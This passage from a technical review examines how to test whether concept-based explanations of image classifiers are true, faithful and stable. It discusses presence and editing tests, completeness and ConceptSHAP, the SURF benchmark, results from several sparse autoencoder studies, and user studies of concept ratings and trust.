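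One feature in a large dictionary was close to a real example of the "chef" case. It was the best match for "sports ball", but the four photos that activated it most were all of tennis, and at least one had no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the feature does not separate the ball from tennis in general. Removing the ball from a tennis photo would show how much of the activation depends on it.

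A selective concept should also stay the same when other attributes are edited. On average, the features matched to an unedited attribute switched on or off in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. Klotz and colleagues call this drift low, but the synCUB figure means that changing one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern, affects about one in five judgements about its other attributes. Not all of the drift comes from the autoencoder, because some attributes share features and the image editor may have changed more than intended.

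The quality of the edits limits what the test can show. The researchers looked at every synCOCO pair that passed an automatic check and rejected 36% of them, mostly because part of the object was still there. In synCUB, they reviewed only the pairs that the automatic check flagged, and estimate that roughly 10% of the unflagged pairs are faulty. The on-off scoring is also crude, because a "chef" feature that weakens but doesn't switch off when the chef disappears counts as not having responded.

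### Concepts that are present but do not define the class

Water in a photo of a ship can pass every test so far, even though it is not part of the ship. It is in the photo, the classifier's score for "ship" may depend on the pixels that show it, and that score may fall when someone edits the photo to replace the sea with a dry dock. To find a spurious correlate, we need to know that the classifier relies on the concept and then judge whether the concept belongs to the class.

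*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* looks for the concepts a prediction relies on by searching for minimal sets that determine it. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all others are erased, but would no longer do so if any concept were dropped from the set. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction.

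In the kitchen example, "stove" contributes 1.8 to the class score and "chef" contributes 0.9. Suppose the highest-scoring other class has a fixed score of 2.0. The model predicts "kitchen" when both concepts are present, because they total 2.7, but not when only one is. The only abductive explanation is therefore {stove, chef}. Erasing either concept changes the prediction, so {stove} and {chef} are both contrastive explanations.

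Because an ordinary vision model has no concept scores to set to zero, the researchers erase concepts by mapping the model's internal representation into CLIP's vector space, removing the part that points towards those concepts, and mapping the result back. Checking every combination of a few hundred concepts would be impossible, so they assume that restoring an erased concept never changes a prediction from the original class to another.

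Many of the explanations mix concepts that Gemini 3 Pro judged relevant with ones it judged irrelevant. One of the most widely applicable explanations of CLIP's "ship" predictions combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". "Sea" is probably a spurious correlate, because ships are usually at sea. "Sausage" almost certainly doesn't belong to the scene. The method shows only that both concepts affect the prediction, so telling them apart requires checking whether each is present in the scene. For the other networks, an odd concept may also come from the mapping into CLIP's space. The researchers suggest this could be why the explanations for one type of network looked less plausible than the rest.

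Removing suspected spurious concepts from a model shows whether they cause errors. Gentile and colleagues tested this with CLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset of images of land and water birds, often shown against the wrong background. They split the weights of individual attention heads into separate directions, described each direction in a few words, and used a language model to pick out the ones related to the background. Then they set the strength of those directions to zero. The worst group in the table is the combination of bird and background on which the model is least accurate.

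| CLIP model | Accuracy, all photos | Accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole attention heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing the same number of random directions made the model slightly worse, so the improvement came from the choice of directions. The improvement also required no training photos. Rao and colleagues got a similar effect on a related dataset by manually removing words like "forest" and "beach" from a bottleneck.

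In both cases, someone or something had to decide that the background was irrelevant. That is easy for birds, because the background doesn't change a bird's species. But the study of abductive explanations also used satellite images with a class for seas and lakes. Water is a defining property of that class, even though it is only a spurious correlate of "ship". You can't tell whether a concept is spurious from its activations and weights, because that depends on what the class names mean.

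More data can show whether a classifier depends on a concept, but deciding whether it should requires a judgement about the class. For example, photos of ships in dry docks show whether a ship classifier fails without water, and a failure is a practical reason to treat water as spurious. But a kitchen classifier may also fail when the stove is hidden, and few people would call the stove spurious for that reason.

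### The chef in the empty kitchen

"Chef" is harder to deal with than "water", because the name itself may be wrong. Suppose we edit the kitchen photo to add a chef, and also replace the kitchen with a beach. These invented scores show one possible result:

| | With a chef | Without a chef |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Beach | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Adding a chef raises the "chef" score by 0.3 on the beach or in the kitchen, while replacing the beach with a kitchen raises it by 0.5, so the score responds more to kitchens than to chefs. With a threshold of 0.5, "chef" is active for an empty kitchen and inactive for a chef on a beach. If adding a chef had made no difference, "kitchen-like room" would be a better name for the concept. The explanation would then be that the photo is a kitchen because it looks like one, which is accurate but not very useful.

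The right response to "chef" depends on whether the classifier uses its score. If a separate model such as CLIP produced the list of concepts after the classifier made its decision, the mistake may be only in the explanation, and deleting the word does no harm.

A concept bottleneck uses concept scores to classify a scene. The explanation wrongly implies that a chef is in the kitchen, but it describes the model correctly, because the "chef" score supplies 0.9 of the 2.7 points for "kitchen". If a developer hides every concept that fails the presence test, the list shrinks to "stove" and "tiled wall" and its precision rises from 0.5 to 1. The classifier hasn't changed, though, and the list no longer accounts for a third of the kitchen score.

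Hiding a concept from the explanation should therefore never count as fixing the classifier. The explanation could instead list "chef: not in the photo, contributes 0.9". To repair the classifier, the developer would have to retrain the detector on photos of empty kitchens and of chefs elsewhere, or set the weight of "chef" to zero. Setting the weight to zero is quicker, but if the final layer is then retrained, a related concept such as "apron" could replace "chef".

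### A protocol for the kitchen photo

The order of these steps puts the cheapest first. The results for the kitchen photo are invented, like its scores.

1. Set aside words that a photo can't show. This removes "spicy" from the description of the scene, but its weight still needs checking, since a meaningless score can affect a prediction. Sorting words without looking at the photo can also go wrong in borderline cases, such as "temperature" for a photo of a thermometer.

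2. Check the remaining concepts for presence with an object detector. A person should review whatever it rejects and a sample of what it accepts. "Stove" and "tiled wall" pass, and "chef" fails. The detector may share the classifier's habit of expecting chefs in kitchens, and a correct answer doesn't show that the concept score responds to the right thing.

3. Cover the stove, the tiles and an empty stretch of floor in turn. Suppose covering the stove lowers "stove" from 0.9 to 0.2 and "chef" from 0.6 to 0.4, while covering the floor changes nothing. The "chef" score then depends partly on the stove. This step can miss a score that draws on the whole room, because the rest of the kitchen may be enough to keep it high.

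4. Edit the photo by adding a chef, removing the stove and replacing the kitchen with another setting. A person should check each edit. This shows how much of the "chef" score comes from the chef and how much from the room. One photo can't show whether the pattern is general, so the same edits should be made to several kitchens.

5. Set each concept's score to zero and recompute the prediction. The kitchen score falls from 2.7 to 0.9 without "stove" and to 1.8 without "chef", and stays the same without "tiled wall" or "spicy". "Chef" is thus both false and influential, and the report should list it as a fault. If two concepts carry the same information, removing them one at a time can make both look less important than they are.

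6. Judge whether each concept that is present and influential belongs to the class, and write down the rule used. "Stove" qualifies if the rule is that a concept must belong to what the room is for. "Tiled wall" doesn't, but it has no weight here. Tiled bathrooms and kitchens without tiles would show whether the classifier relies on tiles in some other way. None of these steps can find a correlate that the concept set has no word for, such as the fluorescent light on the ceiling.

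## Does the concept set capture what the model computes?

Relevance and sparsity are properties of the list of concepts, and a list can do well on both while explaining little about the model. For example, suppose a kitchen classifier relies on fluorescent light, but the concept set doesn't include it. An explanation can then name three objects that are in the photo and still miss much of what determined the class.

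Concept bottlenecks avoid part of this problem because they compute each class score from concept scores, although those scores may carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. A network trained without concepts does not compute these scores, so researchers have to test whether the concepts account for its output.

### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how much of a network's accuracy survives when only the concept scores are available. They cut the network at one layer and treat each concept as a direction in the space of that layer's activations. Each part of the input, such as an image patch, gets a score for how closely its activation points in that direction, and scores below a threshold become zero. A small network, the read-out, learns to turn the scores back into activations,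 which then pass through the remaining layers of the original network. Completeness compares the resulting accuracy with the original accuracy:

completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on a task where guessing is right 10% of the time. If predictions made from the concept scores are right 74% of the time, completeness is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.8, which means the concepts recover four fifths of the model's improvement over guessing.

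Concepts that look useless one at a time can be complete together. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of concepts are present, where each concept is present half the time. Someone who knows whether every concept but one is present can still only guess the output, so completeness is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1.

For a classifier of film reviews, Yeh and colleagues reached a completeness of 0.97 with only four concepts. Two of them matched mostly negative passages, with words like "awful" and "waste", and the other two matched mostly positive ones. On photos of 50 kinds of animals, their method found a concept for grass, which was important for classifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. A complete explanation has to include grass if the network uses it, even though grass isn't part of the animal.

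The completeness score compares the read-out's predictions with the true labels, whereas Kůr and colleagues prefer to compare them with the model's own outputs. If the model and the read-out are both 90% accurate but never make mistakes on the same photo, completeness is 1 even though they disagree on 20% of the photos. Such an explanation doesn't account for any of the model's mistakes, which are often what a developer wants to understand.

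### Dividing the total among the concepts

A completeness of 0.8 doesn't show which concepts matter. Yeh and colleagues divide the total with ConceptSHAP, which adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. It adds the concepts one at a time, records how much each one raises completeness, and averages over every possible order:

*s*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*! ] × [*η*(*S* with *i*) − *η*(*S*)], summed over all sets *S* that lack concept *i*

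Here *m* is the number of concepts and *η* is the completeness of a set. Suppose "stove" alone has a completeness of 0.6, "chef" alone has 0.5, and together they have 0.8. "Stove" adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes after "chef", so its share is the average, 0.45. "Chef" adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes after "stove", so its share is 0.35.

Yeh and colleagues chose this rule because it is the only one that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable concepts get equal shares, a concept that never changes completeness gets nothing, and combining two completeness scores in a weighted sum combines their shares in the same way.

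Interchangeable concepts get equal shares, which can make synonyms look unimportant. "Kitchen" and "small kitchen", for example, would each get only half the credit. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of concepts. The 53 concepts found in the animal photos form about nine quadrillion sets, so researchers have to approximate the shares. For the film reviews, the four shares were 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141, which add up to 0.90, less than the reported total of 0.97.

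### What a flexible read-out adds

If the read-out is powerful enough, a concept set can be complete without explaining anything. In principle, a single score could encode an entire photo in its decimal places, and the read-out could decode it. Real read-outs are far less powerful, but random directions can still preserve much of a bottleneck's accuracy, and they can likewise raise completeness.

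Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object that such read-outs also hide a loss of interpretability. A person who sees a list of concepts has to work out how they lead to the class. If the faithfulness score relies on a network with a million learned parameters for that step, the list may be easy to read, but it doesn't show how the concepts produce the class. Tests of how well people understand the concepts don't measure this difficulty either.

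How much a read-out adds depends on the concepts. Kůr and colleagues used five methods to extract between 5 and 50 concepts from an ImageNet network, and trained new read-outs for each set. These reduced the error by at most about 9% compared with rebuilding the activations and applying the network's own final layers. But all five methods choose concepts that rebuild the activations well, which leaves a read-out little to add. A read-out could add much more to concepts from another source.

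### Rebuilding, deleting and intervening

Researchers test faithfulness in three main ways. They rebuild the model's outputs from the concepts, delete concepts to see how much worse the outputs get, or change a concept and check whether the outputs change as the explanation predicts.

Kůr and colleagues show that rebuilding the activations accurately limits the error in the outputs. If the network's remaining layers can magnify an error by at most a factor of *L*, the output error is at most *L* times the activation error. In their ImageNet network, the actual error at the final layer was about a quarter of this limit. The guarantee doesn't cover what the concepts mean, which needs separate tests.

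Even if the outputs match, the contributions of individual concepts may not add up to them. Suppose a network gives "kitchen" a score of 1 if a photo shows both a stove and a sink, and 0 otherwise. Adding either concept to an empty photo changes nothing, so the contributions measured by adding total 0. Removing either from a photo with both lowers the score by 1, so the contributions measured by removing total 2. Kůr and colleagues prove that if everything after the concept scores is linear, the two procedures agree and the contributions add up to the rebuilt output.

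Deletion tests remove concepts in order of importance, and a steeper drop in the output is taken as a sign of a more faithful ranking. Some methods grey out the pixels that show a concept or fill them in from their surroundings, while others set the concept's score to zero. Kumar and Ahuja consider all of these methods unreliable because it is unclear how to remove one concept completely without affecting others, and because the altered input, such as a photo with a blacked-out region, may be unlike the network's training data. They also cite an attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on such unnatural inputs to hide which features it used on real ones.

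Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, try to delete image regions cleanly by passing a mask through the network along with the photo. The network then ignores activations that depend only on hidden pixels. The edges are still a problem, because padding the edge of a closely cropped tyre can erase its shape, and a background with a hole in it can reveal the outline of the missing object. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore start masking only after the first layer and shrink any mask that covers more than a quarter of the photo. They admit this compromise isn't flawless.

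Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether, which seems too strict. Deleting random regions or directions of the same size shows how much damage any such deletion causes, and any additional damage from deleting the concept is evidence about that concept. Gentile and colleagues used this kind of control when they removed background directions from CLIP.

Yeh and colleagues added five short passages typical of one concept to the end of every film review. The classifier's average score, where higher means more positive, fell from 0.516 to 0.103 with one negative concept and 0.364 with the other, and rose to 0.594 and 0.678 with the two positive ones. These changes are in the expected direction, but a phrase like "wasting my time" would probably lower the score even if the four concepts described the classifier poorly.

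The concept for harsher criticism lowered the model's score more than the milder negative concept did, but it had a smaller ConceptSHAP share (0.280 against 0.306). Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept helps to recognise weakly negative reviews, which the harsher one misses. A concept's effect on the output is therefore different from its contribution to accuracy, and an explanation should make clear which one its importance scores measure.

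### SURF: a read-out simple enough to do by hand

Kumar and Ahuja set three requirements for a measure that rebuilds outputs. The step from concepts to class should be as simple as possible. It should use everything the explanation contains, including the importance of each concept, and the comparison should cover all classes. Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies each concept score by its importance and adds up the results:

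*ŷ*ᵢ = Σₖ *α*ᵢₖ *a*ᵢₖ

Here *a*ᵢₖ is the input's score for concept *k* of class *i*, and *α*ᵢₖ is the importance of that concept for the class. This sum also gave the invented kitchen photo its score of 2.7, and it has no parameters to train.

SURF compares the result with the model's outputs in two ways. SURF_MAE is the average absolute difference between the class scores, over all photos and classes. SURF_EMD converts both sets of scores to probabilities and measures how much probability is on the wrong classes:

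SURF_EMD = ½ Σᵢ |*q*ᵢ − *q̂*ᵢ|, averaged over photos

*q* and *q̂* are the probabilities from the model and the explanation. The result is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. Kumar and Ahuja use both measures because unlikely classes hardly affect the probabilities, while averaging over all class scores gives little weight to the predicted class.

Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. The network classified photos of 101 kinds of objects. The perfect explanation had one concept per class, with its direction and importance copied from the network's final layer. They made a second explanation by replacing the importances with random numbers, and a third by replacing the directions as well. The table shows how often the output rebuilt from each explanation had the same top class as the network's output. ICE is an earlier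 method that rebuilds the activations and passes them through the final layer.

| Explanation | Yeh and colleagues' read-out | ICE's read-out | SURF's sum | SURF_EMD with SURF's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

Yeh and colleagues' read-out scores the random explanation at 97.6% and the perfect one at 9.0%. The perfect concepts contain everything needed to reproduce the outputs, so their low score probably reflects a failure in training the read-out. The random explanation's high score shows that a trained read-out can extract the class from random directions. ICE's read-out detects random directions but ignores the importances, so random importances don't affect its score.

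The test is easier for SURF than for the others. The final layer supplied the perfect explanation, and SURF's sum has the same form as that layer, so SURF was guaranteed to give it a perfect score. ICE's read-out also ranks random concepts far below perfect ones. It fails only if a measure must test importances too, which is a reasonable requirement when an explanation displays them.

### What the SURF benchmark found

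Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to test seven methods that find concepts without labels, all on the same network. The sparse autoencoder used five concepts at a time from a shared set of 505, while each of the other methods found five concepts per class. HU-MCD, by Grobrügge and colleagues, extends MCD. Both represent a concept by several directions instead of one.

| Method | SURF_EMD | SURF_MAE | Same top class | Rank correlation over all classes |
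|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of these methods is faithful. Five of the seven nearly always produce the right top class but do worse on the other classes. Those classes matter because an explanation of why a photo was labelled "kitchen" rather than "bathroom" has to get both scores right.

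SURF_EMD exaggerates some of the failures, though, because it depends on the size of the importances as well as their proportions. Suppose a model scores a kitchen at 3, a bathroom at 1 and a beach at 0. Halving every importance gives scores of 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The order and each concept's share of each score stay the same, but SURF_EMD is 0.215, worse than the sparse autoencoder's error.

CRAFT's importances are probably too small, which would give all 101 classes similar probabilities. This would explain why its error is almost the same as that of the random explanation (0.883), even though it finds the right top class for 90.6% of the photos. Fitting one multiplier per method before the comparison would separate errors of size from errors of content. However, the rank correlation ignores size and is below 0.15 for every method except the sparse autoencoder, so most of the methods do reproduce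 the order of the classes poorly.

One reason is that many of the methods learn the concepts for a class only from photos of that class, but SURF also applies the concepts for "kitchen" to photos of beaches, which those concepts were never meant to describe. Another reason is that ICE, MCD and HU-MCD need a remainder that no concept explains to account for the full class score. Kumar and Ahuja leave out the remainders of MCD and HU-MCD because an explanation can't show them to a user.

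Finding more concepts didn't always help. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two SURF measures. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, and Kumar and Ahuja suggest using the number of concepts at which the improvement levels off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only with few concepts, which qualifies the advantage that Grobrügge and colleagues reported from deletion tests.

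The results also vary with the network and the task. With VGG11, an older network, the sparse autoencoder's SURF_EMD was 0.567, and its top class matched the network's for only 62.4% of the photos. In age estimation, its output differed from the network's by an average of 3.67 years, while the network's own average error was 5.14 years. All these tests were on the final layer. SURF doesn't apply to earlier layers, where the path from concepts to output is not linear.

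### How faithful are GRACE's concepts?

Peirone and colleagues developed GRACE, a decomposition that rebuilds an image or video embedding from words. They measure faithfulness by how well the rebuilt embedding preserves the original model's predictions. The table compares GRACE with SpLiCE and EXPLAIN-R, which normally takes its concepts from machine-written captions. Peirone and colleagues also tested a version of EXPLAIN-R that instead picks the words closest to the embedding.

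| Faithfulness (%) | Matching videos to text | Actions in videos | ImageNet | Flowers | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 77.9 | 35.2 | 60.2 | 41.8 | 66.8 |
| SpLiCE | 70.4 | 29.7 | 51.3 | 26.1 | 51.8 |
| EXPLAIN-R, captions | 63.7 | 25.9 | 50.2 | 16.6 | 45.8 |
| EXPLAIN-R, closest words | 73.9 | 44.5 | 67.7 | 35.0 | 61.0 |

GRACE is more faithful than SpLiCE and the original EXPLAIN-R on all five tasks. The modified EXPLAIN-R does better than GRACE on ImageNet and on recognising actions, so part of GRACE's advantage comes from where it gets its concepts. On ImageNet, GRACE accounts for only 60% of the original predictions.

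These results also show why accuracy can't replace faithfulness. On ImageNet, the caption-based EXPLAIN-R classifies 50.8% of the photos correctly, GRACE 48.0% and the original CLIP model 61.9%. Applying the completeness formula to these accuracies gives EXPLAIN-R a higher score (0.82) than GRACE (0.78), although GRACE reproduces the model's predictions much more often.

Matching the original model's predictions doesn't show that the model uses the concepts. Peirone and colleagues write that they "do not establish a strict causal relation" between GRACE's concepts and the model's behaviour, and that none of the earlier methods they compared on video similarity does so either. Their experiment that sets a concept's weight to zero doesn't establish this relation, because it changes the decomposition, not the original model. To test the model, they would have to change the concept in the photo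 or in the original embedding and see whether the model's answer changes as GRACE predicts.

Faithfulness also doesn't show which vocabulary is right. Peirone and colleagues trained GRACE with 18,490 concepts from ImageNet captions and again with 15,000 from a general collection of captions. Faithfulness on ImageNet was almost identical, at 60.2% and 59.9%. They regard this as evidence of robustness, and it is useful that performance doesn't depend on one particular list. But if the two vocabularies gave different reasons for a prediction, we couldn't use these scores to choose between them.

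### One network, two image sets

Ramaswamy and colleagues got two very different explanations of "hockey arena" in a comparison that used the image collections ADE20k and Pascal and covered three explanation methods.

One method labels each neuron with the concept whose outlined regions best match the areas where the neuron is active. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared labels from two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, and found that 60 of 123 neurons got very different ones. Neuron 239, for example, was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. When they checked the label from the other collection, its score was usually too low to count as a match, which suggests that most of these neurons weren't simply responding to both concepts.

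They also computed two concept activation vectors, one from each collection, for each of 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the collections combined. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was only 0.078, so they were almost at right angles. Yet the vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC above 0.85. For "ceiling", the AUCs were 0.97 and 0.93, but the similarity was 0.27. Many different directions can evidently separate photos with a concept from photos without it, so good detection doesn't show that a vector is the network's own representation of the concept.

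Some of this disagreement may be due to chance. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) show in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that these vectors vary with the random photos used for comparison, and that the variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of photos. Computing two vectors from separate halves of the same collection would show how much disagreement to expect from sampling alone. Any further difference between ADE20k and Pascal would come from the collections themselves.

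The third method predicts the network's output from the concept labels. It explained "hockey arena" with "plaything" and "road" when it used Pascal, and with "ice rink" and similar concepts when it used ADE20k. For "corn field", it gave "dog" as an important concept with Pascal but not with ADE20k. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal photos but only 0.5% of ADE20k photos, so the method had far more opportunity to find a correlation with dogs in Pascal.

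Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled photos that resemble the network's training data. This should help, but few large collections have concept labels. Two collections could also both resemble the training data but label different concepts, which could lead to different explanations.

### Sparse autoencoders trained twice

A sparse autoencoder learns concepts without labels, but the concepts it learns vary with its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on activations from the language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared across training runs. They conclude that the features are a useful way to break down the activations but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

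The share of stable features depends heavily on how many features can be active at a time. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Six statistics from a single run predicted which features would be stable, with an AUROC of 0.869, so researchers can identify many features that are probably unstable without training a second autoencoder.

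An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that several unstable features can together cover the same small region of activation space in every run, even though each run divides the region differently. Suppose one run scores a photo 3 for "stove" and 1 for "pan". Another might score it 4 for "cooking equipment", the sum of the two, and 2 for "stove rather than pan", the difference. You can calculate either pair from the other, so both rebuild the activations equally well, but the explanations differ.

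Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the output. Individual unstable features had little effect and responded mostly to rare, superficial patterns in the text. The low overlap between runs is therefore less worrying, because the features that differ tend to be less important. However, all three studies are about autoencoders, and they don't show that explanations from different image collections agree on the important concepts.

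### What stability would show

An explanation that stays the same across image sets, vocabularies and training runs is less likely to be an accident of any one of them, but it can still be wrong. For example, a detector may output "chef" for every kitchen, whichever image set it is trained on.

Instability also doesn't prove that an explanation is false. Two explanations may describe the same computation in different words, as "stove" and "pan" do in the example above, and would look contradictory if we compared only the words. It is better to check whether they predict the same outputs, especially after someone changes the photo.

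The two explanations make different predictions for the hockey arena. If the network relies on the ice rink, replacing the ice with a wooden floor should lower the score for "hockey arena", and adding toys to the photo should make little difference. If it relies on playthings, adding toys should have a larger effect on the score. Making the same edits to photos of other sports halls would show whether the effect is specific to hockey arenas. If neither edit has much effect, the network is probably using something that both explanations leave out.

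## How far can human judgement be the yardstick?

Most people shown the two explanations of "hockey arena" would find the ice rink more convincing than the playthings, whichever one the network relies on. Their preference would be evidence about hockey arenas, not about the network. But people are the best judges of whether five photos have something in common and whether "chef" is a fair name for it, because the answers depend on how people see things and use words.

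Researchers ask participants to do at least five different things, and the tasks differ in what researchers can check the answers against.

| Task | Possible check on the answers |
|---|---|
| Say whether a group of images shares a concept | groups of unrelated images |
| Say whether a name fits | names of other concepts |
| Say whether they trust an output | whether the output was right |
| Predict a model's output | what the model did |
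| Find a fault | the fault that the researchers planted |

### Shared concepts and fitting names

*Show and Tell* compares SALF-CBM, a concept bottleneck that also shows where in a photo each concept is active, with an ordinary network. Twenty-five people rated 20 neurons from each. For each neuron, they saw the five test photos that activated it most, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the photos shared a concept and whether the neuron's label described a shared concept. SALF-CBM did better on both questions. However, its neurons were trained to match their labels, whereas an automatic method labelled the ordinary network's neurons after training, so part of the difference on the second question may come from that method.

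The five photos that activate a neuron most strongly are the most favourable evidence for its label. Suppose a neuron labelled "chef" is most active for kitchens with a chef and somewhat less active for empty ones. Its top five photos would all show chefs, and it would get full marks on both questions. Photos from the whole range of activations would show that the label is wrong, because they would include the empty kitchens.

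The comparison with another network doesn't show how often people see a common concept where none exists. Wittenmayer and colleagues included a control for this in a larger study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants rated the consistency of 908 concepts from five photos each, with the active regions highlighted. Another 92 questions showed unrelated photos and regions. Participants rated more than half of the concepts mostly or completely consistent. In a second task, they rated how closely pairs of concepts were related, using 990 pairs from the model's hierarchy and 110 random pairs. Most of the hierarchy's pairs got one of the two highest ratings.

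Wittenmayer and colleagues excluded anyone who rated a random group or pair above 3 out of 5, which left 152 participants in the first task and 158 in the second. This removes careless answers, but it also removes the evidence of how often people find patterns in unrelated photos. Among the remaining participants, no random group or pair can have a rating above 3, so a comparison between real and random concepts would be circular. The filter is also more likely to exclude people who answered many questions, since they had more chances to give such a rating. Reporting the ratings of the random groups before excluding anyone would be more informative.

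Narrow concepts also tend to get higher consistency ratings. In the same study, concepts that were rarely active scored slightly better, probably because general concepts activate for more varied photos. A method could raise its ratings by splitting "dog" into breeds, without making its concepts any truer.

To test the model's concept names, Wittenmayer and colleagues asked participants to describe each concept in one or two words without seeing the model's name for it. They measured similarity with a text-embedding model and found that the model's names were much closer to the participants' words than random names were. Letting people choose their own words avoids suggesting an answer, but random names are a weak control. Even if participants wrote "kitchen" and the model's name was "chef", the pair would be far more similar than "kitchen" and "giraffe". Names of things that often appear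 together would be a harder control.

*Concept Retrieval* (Nizan, Shrout and Tal, 2025) tested more directly whether people see a concept in an image. The method takes a photo and finds groups of other images that share a concept with it. Thirty-two participants first looked at a group without the original photo, said whether the images had a concept in common, and described it in one to four words. They then saw a photo and judged whether it contained the concept they had described. This order prevents people from adjusting their description to fit the photo.

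| Photo shown afterwards | Participants who found the concept in it |
|---|---|
| The original | 79% |
| One matched by its objects | 41% |
| A random photo | 33% |

Earlier, 95% had said that the images in a group shared a concept. That figure alone would have made the method look nearly perfect. The 79% includes 17% who found the concept only partly present, and the 33% for random photos gives a baseline for agreement. Some of the matches with random photos may be genuine, because a broad concept like "outdoors" fits many photos, while others may come from people stretching a description. The 46-point gap between the original and random photos is therefore more informative than the 79%. The study used only seven original photos, so it can't show how well the method works in general.

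Highlighting can also influence ratings by directing attention to whatever the images have in common. To control for this, the user study in *FaCT* included 200 concepts both with and without highlights, and no participant saw both versions of the same concept. Other studies that highlight active regions could copy this design.

### What the Clarity study measured

Panousis and Marcos asked 50 people to judge a model's output rather than its concepts. Each participant saw 30 images with the concepts that a model had activated and how much each one contributed, shown in green if it supported the classification and in red if it opposed it. They judged from the concepts alone whether the classification was correct, on a scale from "I'm almost sure it's WRONG" (−2) to "I'm almost sure it's RIGHT" (2). A model's trust score is the average answer over all participants and images. The table shows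 how strongly this score correlated with other measures.

| Measure | Correlation with trust | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 | 0.0001 |
| Geometric mean of Clarity's components | 0.97 | 0.0001 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.0005 |
| Arithmetic mean of Clarity's components | 0.91 | 0.0016 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 | 0.24 |

Fifty people judging 30 images each makes 1,500 judgements, but the correlations compare averages, with one data point per model. The p-values reveal how many models there were, because the test for a correlation *r* across *n* data points uses

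*t* = *r* √(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

For accuracy, eight data points give *t* = −1.30 and a p-value of 0.24, which matches the table. Seven points would give a p-value of 0.29, and nine would give 0.20. The p-values for precision and sparsity are also consistent with eight data points.

The correlations are imprecise because they come from only eight models, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.86 to 0.996 for Clarity and 0.70 to 0.99 for precision. The study is good evidence that people place more trust in models with true concepts, but weak evidence that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does.

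The two measures are also hard to separate because precision largely determines Clarity. Clarity depends on the reciprocals of its three components. Among Panousis and Marcos's 12 main models for CUB, the reciprocal of precision ranges from 1.9 to 6.8, while that of accuracy ranges only from 1.2 to 1.7 and that of sparsity from 1.0 to 1.2. When Panousis and Marcos gave accuracy 2.5 times the weight of precision, Clarity's correlation with trust rose slightly, to 0.98, even though accuracy alone correlated negatively with trust. Precision probably still accounted for most of the differences between models, which may explain the rise.

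Panousis and Marcos conclude from a regression that Clarity is the only meaningful driver of trust. But the regression included only Clarity and sparsity, so it can't rule out that precision alone was responsible. They could use the individual judgements to check whether people trusted a classification more when a larger share of its listed concepts were true.

A high trust score also doesn't mean that people judged correctly. Suppose a model classifies 20 of 30 images correctly. One participant answers "likely right" (1) for those 20 and "likely wrong" (−1) for the other 10, which gives an average of 0.33. Another answers "likely right" every time, which gives an average of 1. The second participant trusts the model more but can't tell its successes from its failures. Subtracting a participant's average answer for incorrect classifications from their average for correct ones would measure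 this ability. The result is 2 for the first participant and 0 for the second.

Participants tended to trust the more accurate models less, the opposite of what good judgement should produce, although with eight models this could be chance. If the relationship is real, it is easy to explain, because the most accurate CUB model had mostly false concepts. People who compare those concepts with the image have good reason to reject the explanation, but they may be wrong to conclude that the classification is incorrect.

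Panousis and Marcos describe low-Clarity explanations as "epistemic noise" that no longer correlates with the model's internal logic. That doesn't fit concept bottlenecks, where the listed contributions add up to the class score even if the concepts don't match the image.

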